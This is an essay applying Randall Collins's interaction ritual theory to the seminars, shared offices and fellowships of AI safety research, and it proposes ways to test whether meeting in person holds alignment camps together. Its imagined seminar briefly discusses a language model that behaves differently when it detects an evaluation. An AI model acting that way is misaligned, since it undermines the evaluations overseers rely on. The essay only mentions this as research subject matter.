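# Interaction ritual chains, emotional energy and the in-person hubs of AI safety research

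## The theory of interaction rituals and the community it is applied to

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidental failure, or a capable system pursuing goals its developers never intended. AI alignment is the part of the field that tries to make a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users want. Researchers in the field work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and small non-profits, and they disagree about what the problem is. Some try to work out what a trained network is computing internally. Others design checks that would hold even if a model were working against its overseers. A few study idealised agents mathematically because they doubt that experiments on present systems will resolve much. An alignment camp is a set of researchers who share a view of the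 problem and a way of working on it, though they often have different employers.

Much of this work happens in Berkeley and London, and a good deal of it is done face to face. A hub is a shared office or venue where people from several organisations work or meet. Retreats take a group away for a few days, and conferences gather a larger crowd for about a weekend. A cohort fellowship trains a selected group together for weeks or months, usually with mentors. All of this costs money that could pay for salaries or computing, so the organisers presumably believe that meeting in person helps research in ways that papers and video calls do not.

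The American sociologist Randall Collins set out his theory of interaction rituals in full in *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004). He defines an interaction ritual as an encounter in which people who are physically together share a focus of attention and a mood, and the focus and the mood strengthen each other. People leave such an encounter with more confidence, an attachment to the group, and words and objects that stand for the group. These effects fade unless they meet again. Nobody appears to have published a study that applies the theory to AI safety, so applying it to the field's seminars and shared offices is an inference from the theory rather than a finding.

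### Durkheim's assemblies and Goffman's greetings

Half of the model comes from *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912) by Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology. Working from reports on Aboriginal Australia, Durkheim described a life that alternated between periods when small groups wandered separately in search of food and periods when a clan, or part of a tribe, gathered for days or months of ceremony. At these gatherings people shouted, moved in unison and did things they would never have done alone. Durkheim called this heightened shared excitement collective effervescence and saw two processes behind it. People who utter the same cry or make the same gesture learn from doing so that they are of one mind. And when one person expresses a feeling, everyone else echoes it, so it grows as it spreads.

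The excitement ends when the assembly breaks up, but Durkheim argued that people keep hold of the feeling by attaching it to an object. A clan is too complicated to picture, so its members attach the feeling to the images that surround them at the ceremony. These show the clan's totem, the animal or plant that gives the clan its name. Similarly, a soldier may die to recover a flag even though losing it would not decide his country's fate. Ideas can also become sacred. Durkheim saw a sign of this when people treat criticism of a belief as an offence in itself, as with the modern belief in progress. Symbols lose their force over time unless people renew them, which he thought was why political parties and churches hold regular reunions.

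Erving Goffman, who published from the 1950s to the early 1980s, applied the same idea to conversation. He argued that "How are you?", which is hardly a request for information, marks what kind of relationship two people have. Nobody minds if it is left out at a ticket window, but a friend feels snubbed. After doing fieldwork incognito on the schizophrenic wards of a mental hospital, he concluded that people label someone mentally ill largely because he keeps breaking small rules of propriety. Goffman held that talk puts those present under pressure to keep one topic going, to take it seriously for the time being, and to uphold a single definition of what is going on. He thought the individual self was the object that gets the most ritual respect in modern life.

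Collins combined the ideas of Durkheim and Goffman and treated each part of a ritual as a variable, so that a gathering may work strongly, weakly or not at all. He dropped the assumption, which many earlier writers had attached to their work, that ritual keeps a whole society in order, because it made every ritual a success by definition. When a ritual works, it binds the people in the room, who may be at odds with the people in the next building. On this view a country consists of pockets of solidarity, as would a research field made up of rival camps. Collins also drew from Durkheim and Goffman the point that rituals make objects sacred as well as honouring objects that already are, and that an object becomes ordinary again if the ritual lapses for long enough.

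A critic can reply that if everything is a ritual, the word explains nothing. Collins admits he is among the worst offenders, since he finds rituals almost everywhere. He defends this by comparing his theory to Boyle's law, which covers gases in all sorts of circumstances but is still informative because it relates pressure to volume, and both vary. The defence is sound if someone can measure the ingredients of a ritual separately from its results. The question of whether anyone can arises again with emotional energy.

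### The four ingredients

Collins lists four conditions that start a ritual off:

1. Two or more people are bodily present in the same place and affect one another by being there, whether or not they are conscious of it.
2. There is a barrier to outsiders, so that participants know who is taking part and who is not.
3. They have a mutual focus of attention: they attend to the same object or activity, and each becomes aware that the others are attending to it too.
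4. They share a mood.

Being in the same place does very little by itself. The review *Emotional processes, collective behavior, and social movements*, which pools research on what people take away from collective gatherings, describes Collins's argument as resting on two preconditions: people have to be physically together and affect one another, and their co-presence then has to turn into focused interaction. Fifty researchers wearing headphones in one hub meet the condition of bodily presence, and perhaps that of a barrier if the building requires a keycard, but nothing else in the list. Collins expected remote versions to work, but weakly, and whether a video link can replace physical presence is a question for experiments.

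The barrier can be a closed door, an invitation list or a vocabulary that strangers do not follow. Mutual focus requires people to be aware that others are attending to the same thing. A hundred people who read the same paper alone at their desks do not have it, since none of them can tell that the others are reading. The shared mood can be any emotion, such as grief at a funeral, amusement at a comedy show, or fear and anger in a fight.

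Focus and mood then strengthen each other. As people become more absorbed in a common activity, they notice more of what the others are doing and feeling. They see their own mood on other faces and feel it more strongly. The stronger mood crowds out other thoughts, which tightens their focus further. Meanwhile, they pick up each other's rhythms of speech, movement and feeling, often without knowing it, a process called entrainment. Eventually emotional arousal levels off, people have had enough for the moment, and the encounter ends.

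Much of this is visible on film. Erickson and Shultz (1982), whose work Collins relies on, recorded junior college counsellors talking with students and charted the talk at twenty-four frames a second. A pair typically settled into a shared beat of about one a second and kept it up as the turn passed from one speaker to the other. Occasionally the beat broke by about a quarter of a second. When the researchers played the tapes back, the participants described those moments as uncomfortable and said little about the stretches when they had been in time. People seem to notice rapport only when it is missing. The recordings cover one kind of conversation, between people of unequal standing, and don't show whether the rhythm produces the rapport or only accompanies it.

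According to *Interaction Rituals at Content Trade Fairs*, which applies Collins's theory to business gatherings, Collins thinks rhythmic and emotional coordination orders an encounter, while other sociologists who study small-scale interaction start from people's ability to reach a shared interpretation. AI safety researchers would probably say that arguments hold their group together. If Collins is right, arguments do this best when people have them in the same room, in a good rhythm, and care how they turn out.

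Ceremony is not on the list, because a fixed procedure helps only so far as it gets people to attend to the same thing. Collins calls an encounter that builds up focus and mood without a set procedure a natural ritual, and one that begins with recognised ceremony a formal ritual. Both can generate membership, but formal rituals draw a harder line between members and others. The membership that grows out of a good conversation is looser, at least until the participants have turned it into symbols and begun to repeat themselves.

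There is also a little game theory in the book. Two people, A and B, each give an encounter no attention, a short spell of attention, or a long one. The payoff is solidarity, and both receive the same amount:

| | B gives none | B gives a short time | B gives a long time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives a short time | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A gives a long time | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The less attentive person determines what both get. Collins uses the game to argue that interaction rituals have no free-rider problem, because nobody can enjoy the solidarity while leaving others to do the attending. But if B gives nothing, A gains nothing by trying, so two people can sit through a dull meeting, each withdrawn because the other is, although both would prefer the outcome worth 3. The game leaves out the effort of taking part, and one distracted person matters much less in a large group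 than in a pair.

### What people take away

A ritual whose ingredients combine well has four outcomes. Members feel group solidarity, the sense that they belong. Individuals gain emotional energy. The group gains new symbols or recharges its old ones. These symbols are words, objects, people or ideas that members associate with the group and defend against disrespect. Members also have a moral feeling that it is right to stand by the group and its symbols and wrong to violate them. Violations make them angry, more so when the violator is a fellow member than an outsider.

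Collins expects righteous anger at a breach to be strongest in groups whose members see a lot of each other and little of anyone else. In loose networks, whose members belong to many circles, a breach is more likely to bring embarrassment and a quiet wish not to invite the offender again. Applied to alignment research, the theory would predict that a camp whose members live, eat and work together takes a public defection harder than a camp scattered over a dozen university departments.

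Emotional energy, in Collins's sense, is the confidence, enthusiasm and initiative that a person carries away from a successful ritual and keeps for some time afterwards. He treats it as a continuum. At the high end a person speaks up, starts things and feels that what they are doing is right. In the middle is an unremarkable normal state that nobody would call an emotion. At the low end are passivity, loss of interest and depression. A person's level also varies with the kind of company, so someone may be full of initiative among professional acquaintances and freeze at a drinking party.

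Unlike emotional energy, joy and anger are brief and interrupt what a person is doing. In the model, such emotions are the ingredients of a ritual. Mourners at a funeral, for example, arrive sad, become sadder together, and leave more attached to one another as a result. Passing emotions also depend on how much emotional energy a person already has. Collins suggests that a person with some energy in reserve responds to frustration with anger, while a person with none becomes depressed. Steadiness and taking the lead are the better signs of high energy, since a loud voice or a lot of gesturing does not indicate it.

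Emotional energy, which each participant has after a meeting, is also easily confused with collective effervescence, the buzz the group shares during it. Separating the two allows the theory to be tested. Explaining regular attendance by saying that people find the meetings energising is circular if the only evidence that they find them energising is that they attend. Collins knew that critics called emotional energy a tautology and responded with an appendix on measurement. An observer can record entrainment at the height of a meeting from gaze, posture, overlapping laughter and the gaps between speakers. Afterwards, the observer can record each person's energy from their own reports and from how they approach the next encounter, including whether they move first, hesitate, look away or let somebody else set the tempo. The observer can then check whether the entrainment predicted the energy.

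The appendix lists other measures, including hormone levels, but much was still guesswork in 2004. Collins estimated that emotional energy has a half-life of between a few hours and a few days, and said that nobody had measured the decay.

### Chains of encounters

An interaction ritual chain is the sequence of encounters a person moves through, each one supplying the emotional energy and symbols they bring to the next. Two people meet, each with some level of energy and a stock of things to talk about. Depending on how the meeting goes, it raises or lowers their energy, makes some of their symbols more vivid and others a bit embarrassing, and perhaps adds a new phrase or joke. Each then takes these changes into a meeting with somebody else.

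Collins set out the core of this theory in a 1981 paper. According to *The emergence of social order in everyday interacting*, which quotes that paper at length, he saw an institution as nothing more than people repeating the same small behaviours, and he asked why they repeat them so often. His answer was that people want to feel they belong to a coalition, and that they gain some energy when others accept them into an interaction. On this view, an alignment camp consists only of its members' talks, lunches, co-written papers and arguments, and it would cease to exist if these stopped.

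Collins borrows the idea of a market from economics because people have limited time and many possible encounters. He thinks they choose by feeling rather than calculation, drawn to the situations that have recently left them energised and finding reasons to skip the others. Emotional energy is the common measure that lets them choose between things as different as a seminar, a church service and a drink with an old friend. Rituals also cost money, for rooms, travel and the years of training needed to follow the conversation, and people work partly to pay these costs.

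People need shared symbols to have something to talk about, but they get on better when their emotional energy is unequal. Two people who are each used to being the centre of attention seldom make good company for each other, and an ambitious speaker does best with listeners who have enough energy to respond but do not insist on leading the conversation. According to Collins, people of middling energy learn the most, because they are willing to defer for a while and so pick up the symbols of the circle they are joining, while the very confident will not defer and people with very low energy cannot get in.

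The emotional energy from a meeting also decays. Assuming a half-life of three days, which is near the high end of the guess, about a fifth of the lift would remain after a week and about a thousandth after a month. If that is roughly right, an annual conference or retreat cannot hold a group together by emotional energy alone. The group also needs something to sustain it between gatherings, which could be smaller meetings or symbols. Symbols last longer than the emotional energy because people keep using them in conversation, in writing and in their own thoughts, and each use reminds them a little of the gathering. But symbols also fade if no new gathering recharges them.

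Collins illustrates the fading with religious conversion. People mostly convert at big, intense evangelical meetings, but a considerable proportion stop taking part within a year, and many convert more than once. The pattern fits the theory, though it would also appear if large meetings simply attracted many people who were never going to stay. A related point, harder to explain away, is that people can sincerely hold a view during an encounter that calls for it and fail to act on it elsewhere, because their conviction depends on the situation. A researcher who comes home from a retreat convinced that one approach to alignment is the only serious one, and is back on her old project three weeks later, may have been sincere throughout.

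### Rituals that fail, and people at the edge

In a successful ritual, the participants' shared focus and mood build on each other until they feel uplifted. A failed ritual produces little or no entrainment, and people leave it indifferent, bored or wanting to escape. Collins gives the example of New Year parties. At the good ones, people spend the last hour or two before midnight making noise at each other, blowing whistles in strangers' faces and throwing streamers, and by midnight the whole room is one crowd and strangers hug. At the staid ones, guests keep having intelligent conversations in twos and threes, so the room never acquires a shared focus, and soon after midnight everyone is tired. The ritual fails there because small private exchanges use up the attention a large gathering would need.

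In an empty ritual, people recite the words and stand when they should, but they share no mood. Formal rituals are more likely than natural ones to become empty, because people can keep following a procedure long after the emotion has gone, whereas a dull conversation stops.

A forced ritual is one in which somebody puts on enthusiasm that the occasion does not warrant. Others can get livelier as a result, but the person forcing it uses up energy trying to look energised, whereas a natural ritual would have supplied that energy. Academics know this from the dinners and sociable chats of job visits, and call the result interaction fatigue. Collins thinks that the drain is worst when people push themselves without anyone compelling them, and that repeated forced rituals make them averse to that kind of occasion. At a hub, the person most likely to be affected is whoever hosts every dinner.

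Even a successful ritual does not benefit everyone equally. The person at the centre gains most, partly because he sets the rhythm. He can anticipate what comes next, so his thoughts run smoothly, while the others adjust to him and leave some of their half-formed sentences unsaid. Chambliss (1989) found something like this among competitive swimmers. Consistent winners kept to their own carefully built routines, while losers watched the winners and adapted to them. The person an audience watches also becomes a kind of group symbol. Collins compares the gathering to a battery that all the participants charge, with this person taking a larger share of the excitement they produce together.

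People at the edge of a gathering gain less emotional energy. Some make up part of the difference by attaching themselves to the central person and enjoying the reflected energy, while others resent getting less. Anyone the group pointedly shuts out loses energy. People who must show respect for a superior's commands also usually lose energy, while the superior keeps or gains it. Energy helps a person take the centre next time, so these differences tend to accumulate along the chain. Several people can rarely rise together because attention in any one gathering is limited.

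Confident people tend to move to the centre of a room, so an observer who finds that central people are more energetic may only be seeing a selection effect, a difference caused by who joins a group or takes up a position rather than by what happens to them there. To support Collins, the observer would have to find that the same person's energy rises after time at the centre and falls after time at the edge.

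### A seminar that works, and the same seminar falling flat

Imagine a weekly research seminar on a Tuesday afternoon in a shared office. Twenty people come, from four or five organisations. This week's speaker has been testing whether a language model behaves differently when it can tell it is being evaluated, and she has one result she cannot explain.

Bodily presence is easy because the room is slightly too small and people sit close together. There is a barrier to outsiders because the door is shut, only people who work in the building were invited, and the talk assumes terms that a visitor would not know. The speaker puts up a single graph and leaves it there. Laptops are closed, and when she points to the odd part of the curve, everyone looks at it and can see the others looking. The mood is curiosity with some unease, because if the result is real, many published evaluations are in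 doubt, including those of people present.

Then the arousal builds. Someone asks whether the effect survives a change of wording, and she answers before he has finished. Somebody laughs. Questions start to come without gaps, people lean forward, and a junior researcher who has not spoken all term gets up and draws an alternative explanation on the whiteboard. Two people argue with it, a third defends it, and one of them calls the model's behaviour "company manners". Within ten minutes the whole room is using the phrase. At about half past five the arousal levels off. Nobody has settled the question, but the talk slows, and a group goes off to eat.

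All the outcomes are present by the next day. People show solidarity by speaking of "our Tuesday seminar". Emotional energy has risen, so the speaker writes until midnight, and in the morning the junior researcher sends a proposal to a senior person she would not have dared to approach a week before. "Company manners" has become a group symbol. By the following Monday most of the lift has worn off, but members have used the phrase all week and look forward to the next meeting, and a few arrive early. The moral feeling becomes visible a month later, when members are annoyed by a stranger at a conference who calls the whole idea a gimmick, and much angrier when one of their own says the same thing online. The gains are uneven, and a visitor in the back row who did not know the terms goes home feeling rather stupid and does not come again.

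In another week, the same people meet in the same room for the same hour. The speaker goes through forty slides on a paper that most of them have already read. A deadline is close, and six laptops are open. Bodily presence is as good as before, but the mutual focus has gone, because anyone who looks up sees other people looking down. The barrier to outsiders is also weaker, since someone has propped the door open and people keep passing through to the kitchen. The group has no common mood to build on, because one person is worrying about his funding, another is bored, and a third is quietly furious about the deadline. A question gets a halting answer, followed by a silence. Two people at the side start their own conversation. Everyone attends a little less because the others are attending less, as in the payoff table, and several of them would have to start paying attention at once to reverse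 this.

The organiser notices and tries to revive the conversation by asking three cheerful questions in a row, speaking more loudly than usual. The talk picks up for a few minutes, but this is a forced ritual, and he goes home exhausted. The applause at the end is an empty ritual. Nobody coins a phrase or writes until midnight, and several people find reasons not to come next Tuesday.

The model does not depend on which speaker was right. The paper with forty slides may have been better science, and the argument at the whiteboard may have rested on a bug. A sceptic could also say that the week was lively only because the result was interesting, and that rhythm and closed doors made no difference. One pair of seminars could not refute him, but his explanation would be less plausible if dull results in well-run seminars regularly left people keener than exciting results in badly run ones.

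Suppose the flat weeks continue. Attendance falls from twelve to seven. The organiser, who has begun to dread Tuesdays, moves the seminar to every other week and then stops holding it. The old members still say hello in the kitchen. The phrase "company manners" stays in the titles of shared documents for a while, but by the time a new arrival asks what it means, the person she asks has to think before answering.

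## What the theory says about schools of thought, and what would test it

Collins studied schools of thought, which can outlive their founders, before he published the full theory. *The sociology of philosophies* (1998) traces who taught, befriended and argued with whom among more than 2,600 philosophers, from ancient China, India and Greece to twentieth-century Europe. It ranks them by how many pages histories of philosophy give them, and counts 136 as major. Chapter 5 of *Interaction Ritual Chains* uses the results to explain where ideas come from and where people get the drive to work on them.

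### Lectures, coffee houses and thinking alone

In Collins's account, lectures and debates are the rituals of intellectual life. An audience concentrates on the same words and techniques of argument, and these become group symbols. A concept then stands both for its subject and for the people who argue about it, and sets them apart from those who reject it. The rival groups all hold truth sacred. Collins (2002) points out in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* that even sceptics want others to take them seriously.

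In Collins's theory, thinking is conversation inside the head. He borrows an example from Wiley (1994) of a girl of thirty months who drops eggs on the kitchen floor one after another while telling herself, in her mother's voice, "Mustn't dood it!" Adults do the same silently. A researcher drafting a paper, for example, imagines her colleagues' objections and answers them. Collins adds that people are drawn to the imagined conversations that give them the most emotional energy, much as they are to good company, so an argument that went well at lunch comes to mind easily at the desk.

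In Collins's theory, the creative drive of famous thinkers is emotional energy. Major philosophers worked extremely long hours, and some said that ideas came to them as if by dictation. Collins found that they also had more ties than lesser philosophers to eminent teachers, eminent contemporaries (opponents as well as friends) and successful pupils. A pupil who merely repeats a great teacher's ideas becomes a minor figure, so Collins concludes that successful pupils must get something besides ideas from the contact. He thinks they get the teacher's confidence that the subject matters more than anything, and a close view of how someone at the centre of a field argues.

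Peers matter too. Future philosophers often belonged to a group that met in coffee houses, taverns or editorial offices before any of them was known. In the early 1840s the young Karl Marx belonged to a Berlin coffee-house circle called Die Freien ("the free ones"), whose members competed to produce the most radical criticism of Hegel. Such a group can turn a mediocre lecturer into a memorable one, because its members arrive already convinced that he is important. The group tends to break up once its members start to succeed. Collins thinks only three to six rival schools can get attention in a field at once, so former friends have to distinguish themselves from each other. Marx's first notable works, for example, attacked most of Die Freien. A cohort fellowship in AI safety gives each fellow both a mentor and a peer group.

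The historical evidence is weaker than its scale suggests. Collins accepts that having successful pupils is part of what makes a teacher famous, so some of the link between great teachers and great pupils comes from the way he measures greatness. Famous teachers can also choose the ablest students, so selection may explain some of the link. Biographers presumably look harder for Hegel's friends than for those of a little-known philosopher.

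AI safety may not behave like philosophy. Collins distinguishes philosophy from what he calls rapid-discovery science, in which researchers settle disputes quickly and move on. He leaves open how the natural sciences reach consensus and confines his claim about lasting rival schools to philosophy, the humanities and the social sciences. AI safety has disputes of both kinds. An experiment can show within weeks that a monitoring method misses an attack, but nobody can yet run the experiment that would settle how a much more capable system will behave. If Collins is right, ritual should matter most to the camps whose central claims are hardest to check.

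### Why writing and print did not replace meeting

Collins found that personal ties mattered no less to philosophers after printing, even though books let people study philosophers they had never met. The Vienna Circle and the Paris existentialists made their names by publishing, yet their networks looked much like those around Socrates and Mencius more than two thousand years earlier. Collins expected email to make as little difference as print had.

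Collins gives two reasons. A text passes on ideas but not the energy and manner of the person who wrote it. Also, people in regular contact know where an argument is about to go, who will object to what, and which questions have just opened up, while an outsider has to work all this out. He describes the person at the edge of a field as someone who reads, and perhaps teaches, ideas that have already become central elsewhere.

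Only the first of these reasons depends on emotion. The second is about information, so faster communication could weaken it. AI safety researchers circulate drafts and post half-finished arguments online within hours, so someone outside Berkeley or London can follow much of what insiders are thinking. Personal networks persisted through the age of print, which suggests that contact gave people something books did not, but that could have been either enthusiasm or early news.

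### Cohesion and fading, in things an observer can count

To test the theory on alignment camps, an observer needs a measure of cohesion that refers to neither energy nor attendance. Otherwise a lively meeting would count as evidence of the cohesion it is supposed to cause. A camp is cohesive to the degree that its members stay, keep working together and keep using its shared ideas. Four counts capture most of this:

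1. **Members who stay.** Of the people working on the camp's approach in one year, how many still work on it the next year, whoever employs them? If twenty were at work in January and fifteen still are the following January, the camp has kept three quarters.
2. **Joint papers.** What share of members' papers have another member as co-author?
3. **New entrants.** How many people begin work on the approach each year?
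4. **Vocabulary.** Do people other than those who coined the camp's terms use them in new work, to do some reasoning, rather than in a paragraph on past research?

A camp fades when these counts fall together for two years and its members turn to other problems. The two-year period is arbitrary, but one year is too short, because a bad year may only mean that several people were finishing doctorates.

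Splitting is also different from fading. Collins argues that schools with growing support tend to split, because there are new careers to compete for, while schools losing support tend to unite. The circle around Sartre began to quarrel soon after it became the centre of French intellectual life. A camp that divides into two groups, each with its own papers and recruits, has lost cohesion, but its ideas have not faded.

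The counts can also mislead because declining schools sometimes do outstanding work by joining forces with old rivals. Francisco Suárez built the last great system of medieval-style scholastic philosophy by combining two schools that had fought for centuries, just as Descartes and his contemporaries were displacing all the scholastic schools. The number of papers a camp writes with other camps could therefore rise while the camp is declining, so the second count should include only papers that members write with each other. Vocabulary can also mislead, since a term may survive because the whole field has adopted it and nobody needs the camp any more.

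### Five predictions

Collins did not write about alignment camps. The predictions below are inferences from his model.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Members who meet more often stay longer | Departures rise after a camp cuts its meetings, with funding and results unchanged | Camps that meet once a year keep as many people as camps that meet weekly |
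| Energy decays between meetings | Confidence and initiative jump after a gathering and fall back within days | The lift lasts for months without further contact |
| Barriers raise solidarity | Closed groups stay together better than open groups of similar size and funding | Open groups do equally well |
| An office without a common focus adds little | People start projects with those whose seminars they share | Sitting at nearby desks is enough |
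| People at the margin leave first | Those whom others rarely listen to or cite leave before central members of similar ability | Position in the group makes no difference |

A simple calculation connects the first two predictions. Collins gives no formula, but suppose every successful meeting adds the same lift, which has a half-life of *h* days. If the group meets every *T* days, the fraction of one meeting's lift that survives until the next is r = 0.5^(T/h). Just before a new meeting, a member still has r of the lift from the last meeting, r² from the one before, and so on, which adds up to r/(1 − r) times the lift from a single meeting.

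With a half-life of three days, someone who meets the group daily starts each meeting with 3.8 lifts left over from earlier ones. With weekly meetings the figure is 0.25, and with monthly meetings it is about 0.001. If the half-life is only twelve hours, daily meetings leave 0.33 and weekly meetings leave practically nothing. The 3.8 figure is surely too high, because Collins holds that people tire of a ritual for a while after it peaks, so the lifts would not simply add up. Still, with either half-life, daily contact should sustain people much better than a monthly event, provided the daily contact works.

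Shared offices complicate the prediction about barriers. Collins contrasts intellectual "fortresses", whose members have their own institutions and trade insults with outsiders, with cosmopolitan centres where several networks cross. In eleventh- and twelfth-century Spain, Muslim and Jewish scholars served at the same small courts and moved between them. Maimonides and Averroës came out of the same network in Córdoba, and Collins imagines that its members felt more at home in it than in any religious or political party. A hub that houses several alignment camps may similarly make people loyal to the hub while weakening their ties to their own camp. Good feeling in a shared building would then be poor evidence that any particular camp is cohesive.

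The last prediction is about averages, because some marginal people stay in a field for decades. Collins writes that people who fail to win attention lose energy and drop out of the competition. But he also describes the carper, who showed promise when young, never became prominent and stays at the edge of the field criticising everyone's new work.

### What else could hold a camp together

Money is the most obvious rival explanation, and Collins supplies some of the best evidence for it. In Hellenistic Greece the Platonists, Aristotelians, Stoics and Epicureans had organisations with property and ongoing funding. Collins concludes that schools with secure support can withstand any amount of criticism without giving up their basic ideas. Buddhist philosophy in India, by contrast, declined after its monastic universities lost their economic and political backing. But an organisation with property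 also gives its members somewhere to meet, so we cannot separate the effects of money and ritual in these cases. Comparing camps with similar budgets but different meeting habits would be more informative. It would also help to find a camp where attendance dropped well before a grant ran out.

A researcher may love the Tuesday seminar and still accept an offer from an AI company. The people with the best offers are usually the best known, so if jobs explain departures, central members should leave first, whereas Collins's model implies that marginal members should. Someone who carries on the camp's work inside a company has changed employer without leaving the camp, so an observer should not count them as a departure.

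Selection is harder to rule out. People who already care about an approach come to more of its meetings and would probably have stayed anyway. The best remedy is random assignment, such as a programme allocating some places by lottery or an office assigning desks at random. Failing that, researchers can compare people whom a programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

Perhaps camps last when their research succeeds. A method that works attracts students and funders whether or not people enjoy the meetings. Collins would agree in part, since he thinks that winning attention is energising. To separate this explanation from his, researchers could compare camps that have good results but seldom meet with camps that have poor results but meet often.

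A camp may also depend on one person. Collins found that philosophical circles typically had one leader who organised their resources and another who stood for their ideas, though sometimes a single person did both. A camp can survive the death of the leader who stood for its ideas. George Herbert Mead died partway through a lecture course at the University of Chicago, and his teaching assistant, Herbert Blumer, finished it. Blumer went on to name Mead's approach symbolic interactionism and made it a research programme for the next generation of sociologists. Collins suggests this was possible because Mead was little known outside a local following, so Blumer could become eminent without competing with him. Losing the organiser may do more damage, since meetings and fundraising can stop together, which makes it difficult to tell which loss mattered.

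Finally, meetings may help because people learn things at them. Someone who hears that an experiment failed, or which grant-maker is interested in what, can save three months. This explanation makes many of the same predictions as Collins's, but they differ on repetition. If information is what counts, a meeting where everybody already knows the material is a waste of time, and good notes should replace most other meetings. In Collins's model, a familiar talk can still bind a group if people attend to it together with some feeling. The benefits should also last longer if they come from information, because knowledge does not halve every three days as emotional energy is supposed to.

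### Is emotional energy visible apart from success?

The most damaging objection to Collins is that he infers emotional energy from the achievements it is meant to explain. He calls great philosophers energetic because they wrote a lot and worked obsessively, and then says that energy made them productive. Gilbert (2016), in *Elias and the Sociology of Ideas*, complains that emotional energy is "a kind of black box" that switches on when two philosophers meet.

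Collins responds in his appendix on measurement, where he separates a group's entrainment during a meeting from each person's energy afterwards. He wants several measures of each. He considers hesitations and false starts good signs of low energy, since a confident person speaks fluently and gets the floor without a struggle. He gives little weight to facial expressions, which mostly show passing emotions. He thinks questionnaires should ask how people felt in a particular situation, because asking how energetic they have been in general hides the ups and downs that the theory is about.

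The rhythm of talk can show both solidarity and energy. Erickson and Shultz, who charted conversations frame by frame, distinguished five patterns. Collins reads a shared beat as solidarity, and he reads a lack of solidarity when both speakers lose the beat or each keeps a different tempo. In the other two patterns one person sets the rhythm, either because the other falters or because one speaker comes in about a fifth of a second early or late and the other adjusts. Collins takes these as signs that the person setting the rhythm has more energy. Gregory's work in the 1990s points the same way. In conversations that people rated as more satisfactory, their voices converged in a low-frequency hum that they did not notice making.

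Collins also wanted researchers to follow the same people through a chain of encounters, perhaps in a laboratory over several days. At a hub, an observer could film a term of seminars, ask participants the morning after each one what they had started doing, and check a year later who was still working on the camp's approach. Somebody should score the films for entrainment before anyone knows who left.

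Many of Collins's signs of energy are also signs of rank. A director gets the floor easily and sets the pace because people depend on her for funding. Comparing each person's behaviour across different meetings would deal with some of this. Success also complicates the measurement, since Collins says that people who find a place at the centre become energised by it. A researcher who has just had a paper accepted will look full of initiative at the next seminar, whatever the seminar is like. The observer therefore has to measure energy before the success and record any good news between measurements.

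The charge of circularity largely holds for the historical evidence. Nobody can film or question a dead philosopher such as Hegel, and the best signs of his emotional energy are his books, which the energy is supposed to explain. Living researchers can be filmed and questioned, so the charge does not rule out testing the theory on them.

### Thinkers on their own, and groups that never meet

Collins's account of creativity also has to explain people who seem to have been creative alone. Gilbert's example is Søren Kierkegaard, who published more than ten major works between 1843 and 1848 and left 7,000 pages of journals. Collins connects him to the German philosopher Friedrich Schelling, whose lectures he attended. But Kierkegaard wrote that the lectures disappointed him, and there is no evidence that he sought a private conversation with Schelling. Some of the fragments that open *Either/Or*,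 his first major work, began as notes from his early twenties. Gilbert argues that Collins's theory cannot explain Kierkegaard's creativity through his Danish contemporaries either, because Collins counts only canonical philosophers as powerful contacts. Gilbert looks for the explanation in Kierkegaard's unusual upbringing and in a Copenhagen elite that was losing its authority.

Collins would reply that a solitary writer is still in conversation with people he has met, and that apparent loners usually turn out to have had good connections. Arthur Schopenhauer, the model of the embittered outsider, had studied under Fichte and belonged to Goethe's circle before his Berlin lectures failed in 1820. The reply is reasonable as long as someone can name the meetings. If any thought counts as an inner ritual, no solitary thinker could be a counterexample. Gilbert's case seems to weaken Collins's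 way of counting contacts more than his claim that contacts matter, because the Copenhagen Gilbert describes was full of churchmen and critics arguing with one another.

A group that holds together without meeting would be a more serious problem for the theory's account of alignment camps than one gifted recluse. *Online incel forums generate "dark emotional energy" that reinforces toxic group identity* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in *Acta Sociologica* of forums for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The researchers found that these communities hold together and keep their ideology through repeated exchanges of despair and resentment. Collins expected remote rituals to work weakly, so an online group with some solidarity does not refute him, but it does weaken any claim that a camp must meet in person to last. To show how much meeting in person adds, researchers would need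 to compare the online group with a similar one that does meet.

### Groups that drain their members

The despair on the forums is a further difficulty for the theory, because it is hardly what Collins means by high emotional energy. He places emotional energy on a single scale from enthusiasm to depression, so a group whose members make each other miserable should break up. Boyns and Luery (2015), in *Negative Emotional Energy*, propose that the energy has a positive and a negative form. A person could then leave a gathering with plenty of drive and direct it into resentment or fear. Some AI safety researchers believe their subject could decide whether humanity survives, so shared dread could plausibly hold a camp together.

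Collins partly answers this already. In his model, shared grief can turn into attachment, and he expects outsiders, subordinates and people who force their enthusiasm to lose emotional energy while others gain it. An intense group can therefore drain many of its members without contradicting the model.

But these answers could also make the model impossible to disprove. If a camp that meets every day loses half its people, a defender can always say that the meetings were forced or that the people who left were marginal. The prediction that frequent meetings keep people in a camp can be tested only if observers decide which meetings were forced, and who was marginal, from recordings made before anyone leaves. They should also ask those who stay how they are doing, because a camp can score well on all four measures of cohesion while its members are worn out.

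## Experiments on presence, synchrony and bonding

Collins wrote in *Interaction Rituals and the New Electronic Media* (2011) that the question people ask him most about his theory is whether electronic media are changing the conditions for rituals. The answer bears on whether alignment camps need offices and retreats. Bodily presence is the first ingredient on Collins's list, but he explains its importance mostly in terms of rhythm and people noticing what others are attending to, both of which might be possible without bodily presence.

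### What Collins expected of remote contact

In 2004 Collins said that experiments could settle the question by comparing how much shared attention and emotion each medium produces, and how much solidarity and energy people take away. He had no such experiments, so he argued from familiar cases. He thought a funeral by conference call would feel wrong because the mourners could not see each other's faces. Television does better, he argued, mainly because it shows close-ups of the crowd and carries its noise. He suggested watching a match with the sound off, then listening without the picture, and expected the sound to draw viewers in more. He also noted that live sport still attracts crowds although the view is usually better at home, and that fans who cannot get tickets to a big game often gather to watch it on television.

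From these cases he predicted that remote contact gives people some sense of membership, but always less than meeting in person. He also predicted that the more people interact remotely, the less solidarity, respect for shared symbols and emotional energy they will have. He expected large formal occasions to lose less when broadcast than small informal ones, because they use symbols that people already care about, provided that viewers also meet other members occasionally. He expected email to work worst because it has no shared rhythm. By this reasoning, a researcher far from any hub would get more from the live stream of a big conference speech than from dialling into a colleague's lunch.

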